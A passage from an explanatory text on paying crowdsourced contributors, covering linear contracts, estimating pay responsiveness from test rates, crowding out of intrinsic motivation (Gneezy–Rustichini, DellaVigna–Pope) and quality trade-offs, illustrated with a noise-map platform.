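When the platform maximises profit, a linear contract is not generally guaranteed to earn half of what the best contract earns. Dütting and colleagues describe cases with n effort levels in which the best linear contract earns only 1/n of the best contract's profit, even though the payer knows the agent's type. In those cases, each harder effort level produces a much more valuable result, but the extra cost is nearly as large as the extra value. An agent paid a fixed share of the value therefore chooses the harder level only if that share is nearly all of it. A contract that pays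 only for the best result avoids this problem.

Hidden costs can make simple linear contracts look better. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022) examines how much a linear contract loses compared with the best contract when effort is hidden and each person's cost per unit of effort is private. If that cost is spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and people near the maximum are too expensive to be worth employing, a linear contract is exactly optimal.

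This is because the virtual cost here is twice the true cost. The payer wants each agent to act as if effort cost double. An agent who receives half the value of the result makes the same choice, since halving the value has the same effect as doubling the cost. This works only if the type scales the person's entire cost. In the noise map example with the evenly spread crowd, only the reservation rate ρ was hidden, and the platform knew the curvature. A flat $5 would get 5 − ρ hours from each person, half the 10 − 2ρ hours that the platform wants, so the rising schedule did better.

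For other distributions, Alon and colleagues prove weaker guarantees:

| Assumption about costs | What a linear contract earns |
|---|---|
| Costs start at zero, and higher costs are never more common than lower ones | at least 1/4 of the total surplus possible |
| Higher costs are never more common, and people with costs up to three times the lowest provide at most a third of the surplus | at least 1/9 of the total surplus possible |
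| Bell curve cut off at zero, with a spread at least 1.8 times its centre | at least 1/3 of the best menu's profit |

A guarantee of a quarter or a ninth is better than it sounds, because it is a share of the whole surplus, which no payer can collect when types are hidden. Alon and colleagues advise against taking the constants literally. They care more that the guarantees don't get worse as the number of effort levels grows, as they do when the type is known. A payer who knows the type can tailor a complicated contract to it in ways a linear contract can't match, but uncertainty about the type makes that tailoring less precise. The best menu in this model is also awkward, since it may need as many bundles as there are types, and the payer's profit can fall when agents' costs come down.

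These results no longer hold if people differ in more than their costs. *Bayesian Agency* (2021) also lets types differ in how effort turns into results. The worst-case loss from a linear contract then grows at least in proportion to the number of types, even if people choose between only two actions. On a noise map, this case would apply to contributors whose recordings differ in quality for reasons the platform can't see.

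#### Paying through an intermediary

A linear share can also be optimal when the requester pays through a middleman. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) models a requester who pays a platform, which then takes bids from workers with private costs and recruits one. If every worker has the same probability of producing each result, giving the platform a fixed share is optimal for the requester, even if the workers' costs come from different distributions.

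In one example, a task is worth $4 if it succeeds, which happens half the time, and each of two workers has a cost spread evenly between $0 and $1. A requester who could see both costs would hire the cheaper worker at cost and earn $1.67 on average. If costs are hidden, the requester can pay the cheaper worker the other worker's cost and earn $1.33 on average. If the requester goes through the platform, the platform's best share is 42%, and the requester earns $0.77. The requester therefore loses more by using the platform than by not seeing the workers' costs.

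#### Contributors with unknown options

Another argument for linear rewards requires no distribution. Dütting and colleagues describe a 2015 theorem by Carroll that a linear contract is optimal when the payer knows only some of the actions open to an agent and wants the highest guaranteed profit.

To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose the platform pays half the value of what it receives, and a contributor with a reservation rate of $2, b = 1 and no intrinsic value records for it. At $5 an hour, they record 3 hours and gain $4.50. If they discover another way of working, they will switch only if they still gain at least $4.50, so the platform must be paying them at least that much. It keeps as much as it pays, so it also earns at least $4.50, whatever the new method is. The guarantee holds only if the platform pays for value it actually receives. If it pays $5 for every logged hour,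 a contributor can log hours with the phone in a drawer, and the platform could lose any amount.

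## Measuring how contributors respond to pay

In the earlier sections, the platform knew either each contributor's ρ_i and b_i or their distribution across contributors. A real platform has to estimate them from how contributors behave, and how well it sets its rate depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### Estimating ρ and b from two rates

Above the reservation rate, the quadratic model makes a contributor's hours a straight line in the rate, and two points determine a straight line. Suppose the platform pays contributor 1 on the second noise map nothing in some weeks and $5 an hour in others, and gets 2 hours and 7 hours. Five extra dollars bring five extra hours, so the response slope is 1 and b = 1. The 2 unpaid hours then imply ρ = −$2. For any two rates r_A and r_B that bring x_A and x_B hours,

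b = (r_B − r_A)/(x_B − x_A)

ρ = r_A − b·x_A

Both test rates have to be above the reservation rate, ρ. Contributor 2 records no hours at $0 and 6 hours at $5, so the formulas give b = 0.83 and ρ = $0, although the true values are 0.5 and $2. The halfway rule would then set a rate of $5 instead of $6. A rate that brings in no hours shows only that ρ is at least that high, so the platform has to test another one.

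The platform also has to assign rates to weeks at random. Suppose it pays $5 only in rainy weeks, when it is short of recordings, and rain cuts contributor 1's hours by 4. The platform sees 2 hours at $0 and 3 hours at $5, so it estimates b = 5 and ρ = −$10. With these estimates, the halfway rule gives a rate of $0.

Hours also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to pay or weather, so the test rates should be far apart. If contributor 1's weekly hours have a standard deviation of 2, comparing ten weeks at $4 with ten at $5 gives an estimate of the response slope with a standard error of 0.9, nearly as large as the slope. Comparing ten weeks at $0 with ten at $5 reduces the standard error to 0.18.

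A platform with thousands of contributors can instead assign each person one rate at random and compare the group averages. This is enough to set a single rate, but personalised rates require several observations of the same person. That person may contribute less than they otherwise would to protect their future pay.

### Intrinsic value stays hidden

The test reveals only the difference k − a, which is all the platform needs as long as pay leaves a unchanged.

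If pay changes the intrinsic value of the work, a, people with the same a − k can respond differently. Suppose that being paid halves a. Contributor 1 has a = $6 and k = $4, and another person has a = $2 and k = $0. Both have a reservation rate of −$2 before the change. Contributor 1's rises to $1, and the other person's rises only to −$1. They worked the same hours unpaid, but at $4 an hour contributor 1 records 3 hours and the other person records 5.

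Estimating "intrinsic motivation" from behaviour therefore requires an assumption about cost. DellaVigna and Pope assume that the first moment of effort costs nothing, so their motivation estimate corresponds to a − k on the noise map.

### Pressing keys for a bonus

DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment assigned about 550 people to each of 18 treatments. Only the wording of the incentive and the running count of earnings on the screen differed. Five of the treatments varied the bonus per point, where a point was one press of each key. The table compares the average scores with two predictions:

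| Bonus per 100 points | Average points | Power cost curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,521 | fitted | fitted |
| 0.1 cents | 1,883 | 1,893 | 1,572 |
| 1 cent | 2,029 | fitted | fitted |
| 4 cents | 2,132 | 2,116 | 3,553 |
| 10 cents | 2,175 | fitted | 6,601 |

The power cost model has three unknowns: the motivation per point, the scale of the cost and its curvature. DellaVigna and Pope solved for them using the averages at 0, 1 and 10 cents, then predicted the other two averages to within 1%. If a platform tests only 0 and 1 cent, the quadratic model gives the straight line, which is far too high at 4 and 10 cents.

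The estimated elasticity is 0.03, so doubling the total reward for a point, including the intrinsic part, raises output by about 2%. When DellaVigna and Pope allowed for differences between workers, the estimate rose to 0.05, but the predictions barely changed.

The motivation estimate is much less robust. Under the power cost curve, intrinsic motivation is worth about 0.00007 cents per 100 points, because the curve is so flat at low effort that almost any reward gets people to 1,521 points. With the straight line, the estimate is 3 cents, about 42,000 times as much. A platform that wants to know what contributors would do unpaid should observe them unpaid instead of inferring ρ from a fitted curve.

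The 0.1-cent bonus tested whether a tiny payment can discourage people. In practice it paid 1 cent per 1,000 points, so most people could earn a cent or two. Output was 24% higher than with no bonus, almost exactly what the model predicts if pay does not change motivation. Without a bonus, 20% of people scored below 1,000 points, compared with under 8% for any per-point bonus, including this one.

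Other treatments bear on how a platform should pay:

- A flat 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points produced an average of 2,136 points. The 4-cent bonus produced about the same but cost roughly 85 cents per person. This fits the last section's finding that a bundle can buy the same work for less than a per-unit rate.
- Delaying the 1-cent bonus by four weeks lowered the average from 2,029 to 1,970, and replacing it with a 1% chance of $1 per 100 points lowered it to 1,896. Contributors may therefore treat a delayed or uncertain $5 as less than $5.
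- Telling people that many participants had scored more than 2,000 raised the unpaid average from 1,521 to 1,848. In the noise map's terms, the message raised a at no cost.

The elasticity of 0.03 probably doesn't apply to the noise map. Participants had already agreed to spend ten minutes on the task and could respond to higher pay only by pressing faster, whereas noise-map contributors choose how many hours to give.

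### Accepting a task online

Dube and colleagues instead measured whether higher pay makes people on Amazon Mechanical Turk more likely to take a task. In one approach, they collected records of about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 and used the time until a batch disappeared as a measure of how readily workers accepted it. In the raw data, better-paid batches took longer to fill. This may be because requesters pay more for unattractive tasks, much as the noise map paid more in the rain, rather than because higher pay drives workers away.

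To remove this bias, they used a method called double machine learning:

1. Split the batches into two halves. On one half, train a model to predict each batch's reward from its title, description, time limit and other features, and another model to predict how long it takes to fill.
2. Apply both models to the other half, and calculate how far each batch's reward and filling time differ from the predictions. Then swap the halves and repeat.
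3. Check whether batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted.

Better-paid tasks filled faster, but only slightly, with an elasticity of 0.08. The method works only if the features capture everything that affects both pay and filling time, so Dube and colleagues also reanalysed five experiments that had set pay at random.

Two of these measured retention. Workers finished a small task and then got an offer to do more for a randomly chosen amount. The elasticity was 0.23 among 328 people offered 10 to 25 cents, and 0.05 among 5,184 people offered 5 to 15 cents.

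The other three measured recruitment. Each began with a small task that asked workers whether they wanted to hear about future work. The researchers randomly divided those who said yes into groups and showed each group the same new task at a different price, so nobody saw what the others would earn. In one of them, 600 people saw each price:

| Pay | Accepted |
|---|---|
| 3 cents | 357 |
| 4 cents | 351 |
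| 5 cents | 371 |

The estimated elasticity here is 0.07 (standard error 0.09), so it could easily be zero. A smaller experiment, with 338 people and pay of 0, 5 or 25 cents, gave a more precise estimate of 0.12 (standard error 0.04) because its pay rates were much further apart.

The pooled elasticity from the recruitment experiments is 0.06, and the precision-weighted average over all five experiments is 0.14. By the rule r/p = ε/(1 + ε), the most profitable pay is 6% of a task's value at an elasticity of 0.06 and 12% at 0.14. Dube and colleagues use a formula that combines recruitment and retention, and conclude that workers receive less than 20% of the value they produce.

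That conclusion assumes that requesters pay the profit-maximising amount. *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu, 2019) shows that wages cluster at round numbers, including in online markets, and attributes this more to employers' imprecision than to workers' preferences. A platform should therefore not copy the going rate on the assumption that it is the best one.

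The elasticity also can't be constant down to zero pay. A constant elasticity implies that nobody would work unpaid, but in the experiment with 338 people, 52% accepted the task without pay. The share rose to 58% at 5 cents and 69% at 25 cents.

### When pay weakens motivation

Payment can reduce a person's intrinsic motivation, which economists call crowding out. Suppose contributor 1 values an hour of recording at $6 when unpaid and $3 when paid any amount. Their reservation rate is then −$2 if the platform pays nothing and $1 if it pays anything.

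| Rate | Hours without crowding out | Hours with crowding out | Platform's profit with crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 | 2 | $20 |
| $1 | 3 | 0 | $0 |
| $3 | 5 | 2 | $14 |
| $4 | 6 | 3 | $18 |
| $5.50 | 7.5 | 4.5 | $20.25 |

Only rates above $3 bring in more hours than paying nothing. Fewer rates raise profit, because the platform also has to pay for the 2 hours it used to get free. Only rates between $5 and $6 earn more than the $20 it makes by paying nothing, and the best rate, $5.50, earns just 25 cents more.

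Paying is still worthwhile for the whole second noise map. The best single rate rises from $6.86 to $7.07 and profit falls from $69.14 to $60.04, which is still three times the $20 the platform would earn from contributor 1's unpaid hours. Contributors 2 and 3 do nothing without pay, so they have no unpaid hours to lose. Crowding out is a bigger threat to a platform that relies mostly on volunteers.

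It also makes the two-rate test misleading. Contributor 1 now records 2 hours at $0 and 4 at $5, which gives b = 2.5 and ρ = −$5. The halfway rule gives a rate of $2.50, at which the platform earns $11.25, much less than it would by paying nothing.

Adding a third rate of $8 fixes this. Contributor 1 records 7 hours at that rate, so the two positive rates give b = 1 and ρ = $1. With b = 1, the 2 unpaid hours imply ρ = −$2. The $3 gap between the two reservation rates is the amount by which pay reduced a, though the test still can't measure a itself.

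#### What other people will think

One explanation is that people contribute partly to be seen as generous, and pay obscures their motives. If contributor 1 records for 6 hours unpaid, the neighbours conclude that they care about noise. At $8 an hour, they might just need the money. In the model of Bénabou and Tirole, observers try to infer from someone's effort how much that person cares about the cause and how much about money. In the simplest case, where the two are unrelated, the reputation gained from an extra hour shrinks in proportion to

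1/(1 + θ²r²)

where θ measures how much people differ in their taste for money compared with how much they differ in their devotion to the cause.

Suppose reputation makes up $3 of contributor 1's $6, and θ = 1. Contributor 1 records 2 hours at $0, 1.5 at $1, 1.6 at $2, 2.3 at $3 and 3.2 at $4. The value falls gradually as pay rises, and contributor 1 records more than with no pay only once pay exceeds about $2.60. In the model, the value can also drop sharply as soon as the platform offers any pay, if people worry about looking greedy.

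The effect depends on others seeing the work, because unseen work cannot build a reputation. But people may also want to think well of themselves, and Bénabou and Tirole show that the same mathematics applies if people judge their own motives by their past actions.

In an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, 238 people could join a blood donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed without payment and 30% agreed when offered about $7. When they could pass the money on to a charity, the share was 53%. Men's answers changed much less. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that being seen as caring matters more to women, which fits the pattern, although the experiment didn't measure that concern.

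Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested the role of visibility in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* and found that money is more likely to backfire when others can see the good deed, because it crowds out the wish to be well regarded.

#### What the offer reveals

Contributors may also infer something about a task from its pay. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) models an employer who knows more than the worker about how hard or unpleasant a task is. A generous bonus then suggests that the employer expects the worker to need persuading. If the noise map suddenly offers $8 an hour for one district, contributors may suspect that the work there is hard or unpleasant.

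Crowding out of this kind requires that the employer know something the worker doesn't, and that the employer be more inclined to offer a reward when that information is bad news for the worker. If employers instead offer larger rewards to people they think highly of, a reward is good news and raises motivation. The first requirement probably fails for most noise-map contributors after a few weeks, because by then they know the work at least as well as the platform does.

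This model also predicts that unpaid effort stays lower after the reward ends. In an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, college students who had been paid to work on a puzzle later played with it less in their free time than unpaid students did. A platform that pays $5 for a month as a test may therefore not get back the 2 hours that contributor 1 used to work for free. It is safer to measure unpaid effort among people the platform has never paid.

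#### Small payments in Haifa

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They gave students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a psychometric test. Every student received 60 shekels for turning up, and the payment per correct answer varied between four groups of 40. A shekel was worth about 29 cents at the time.

| Pay per correct answer | Average correct answers |
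|---|---|
| nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected door to door for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs promised 1% of the takings collected 154, and pairs promised 10% collected 219. Deducting the 1% from the donations would not explain the drop from 239 to 154, since 1% of 239 shekels is about 2 shekels.

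An earlier draft, Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough* (1998), lists every result, which show that most of the effect comes from people who gave up. Four unpaid students answered nothing correctly, compared with eight at 0.1 shekels. Three of 30 unpaid pairs collected nothing, compared with nine of 30 at 1%. Among students with at least 16 correct answers, the gap between no pay and 0.1 shekels shrinks to 33.1 against 30.7 and is no longer statistically significant.

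Other students played the employer and earned 1 shekel for each correct answer by someone else. Of these 53 students, 46 chose to pay that person 0.1 shekels per correct answer out of their own earnings, which, given these results, would have lowered the person's score.

#### Weighing the evidence

Gneezy and Rustichini's evidence for the harm from small payments is fairly weak. With 40 students in each group, a gap like the one between 28.4 and 23.1 would arise by chance about 9% of the time if small payments made no difference. Decision Science News points out that scores varied more within groups than between them. In the 1-shekel group, the gap between the first and third quartiles was 13 answers, as large as the biggest gap between group medians.

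DellaVigna and Pope's opposite result comes from groups of over 500 people each, and the difference of 362 points is more than eight times its standard error. Most of the 208 researchers they surveyed had not expected it. On average, the researchers predicted 1,657 points for the tiny bonus, against the actual 1,883, and about 35% predicted less output than with no bonus. When DellaVigna and Pope pooled six earlier papers that compared very low pay with none, the average effect was close to zero. When they weighted the papers by citations, the effect became strongly negative, because the most cited papers report harm. This may have led experts to expect crowding out more often than it occurs.

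The payment was trivial in both studies, so the difference in tasks is a more likely explanation for the conflict than the size of the payment. Few people press two keys for pleasure or out of principle, so there was little motivation to lose, while people collect for charity because they think it is right. The settings also differ. People go to Mechanical Turk to earn money, so a bonus doesn't change how they see the work. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that payment did make their students see the activity as being about money, and that 0.1 shekels then looked like a bad deal.

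The audience may also matter. The teenagers knew that the organisers would publish how much each pair collected, whereas nobody was watching the people pressing keys. But the audience can't fully explain the difference, since the test scores also fell.

On the noise map, contributor 1's motivation is most at risk of being crowded out by pay, particularly if the map shows contributors' names. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (Dorner and Lancsar, 2023) starts from the same prediction, that crowding out is more likely among people who are already highly motivated. Contributor 3 gets only $1 an hour of intrinsic value, so at worst the platform would have to raise their rate by 50 cents. The platform could keep payments private, or let contributors pass them on to a noise charity, as in the blood donor study. Either would cost much less than overpaying everyone to make up for lost enthusiasm.

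### Quantity against quality

Every estimate so far counts units, but a higher rate can also change the work that goes into each one. Suppose a platform pays for product reviews, and a contributor has 6 hours a week. A careful review takes an hour and gives them $6 of satisfaction, while a hasty one takes half an hour and gives them $1. At a rate of r per review, an hour of careful work is worth r + 6 to them and an hour of hasty work is worth 2r + 2. They therefore write carefully when the rate is below $4 and hastily when it is above $4.

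Suppose a careful review is worth $10 to the platform and a hasty one $2:

| Rate per review | Reviews | Profit if all are worth $10 | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 6 careful | $42 | $42 |
| $5 | 12 hasty | $60 | −$36 |

A platform that only counts reviews sees output double. It estimates b = 1/3 and ρ = $1, so under the halfway rule it would raise the rate further, to $5.50. The platform loses more money when the response appears stronger.

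In this example, the contributor's own satisfaction keeps quality up at low rates, so crowding out would make the problem worse. If pay reduced the satisfaction from a careful review to $4, the contributor would switch to hasty reviews at any rate above $2.

Kingsley, Gray and Suri report in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets* that earlier crowdsourcing research had found that higher pay does not lead to better work. Low pay can still reduce quality if workers resent it. *For love or money?*, a field experiment comparing monetary and non-monetary remedies for this problem, notes that in gift-exchange models, workers who get less than they think they deserve may retaliate through sabotage or subtler means.

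The platform can check a random sample of units and pay only for those that pass. If it rejected every hasty review, the contributor would write 6 careful ones at either rate. Even in the key-pressing experiment, DellaVigna and Pope had to exclude 48 people who scored 4,000 points or more, because they were probably using software.

### Rates outside the test

An estimate that is accurate at one rate can be wrong at another. Suppose the platform tests $3 and $5 on all three contributors to the second noise map and gets 7 and 13 hours. The line through these points leaves out contributor 3, who joins only at $6, so the halfway rule gives $5.33, the lower of the two profit peaks found earlier. At $8, the platform would expect 22 hours and get 30.

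More data at $3 and $5 would only make the platform more confident in the wrong rate. A single test at $7 would reveal the problem, because the platform would get 23 hours instead of the 19 the line predicts. In general, the platform should test rates below and above the one it plans to post, plus at least one well above it.

The length of the test matters too. If contributors know that a rate of $8 will last only a week, they may record then instead of the following week, which makes them look more responsive than they are. People who expect the test to determine their future pay have the opposite incentive. DellaVigna and Pope avoided both problems by testing strangers once, for ten minutes, but such a short experiment can't show whether contributors would still record after six months at the same rate. A platform can find out by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on a different rate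 for that long.
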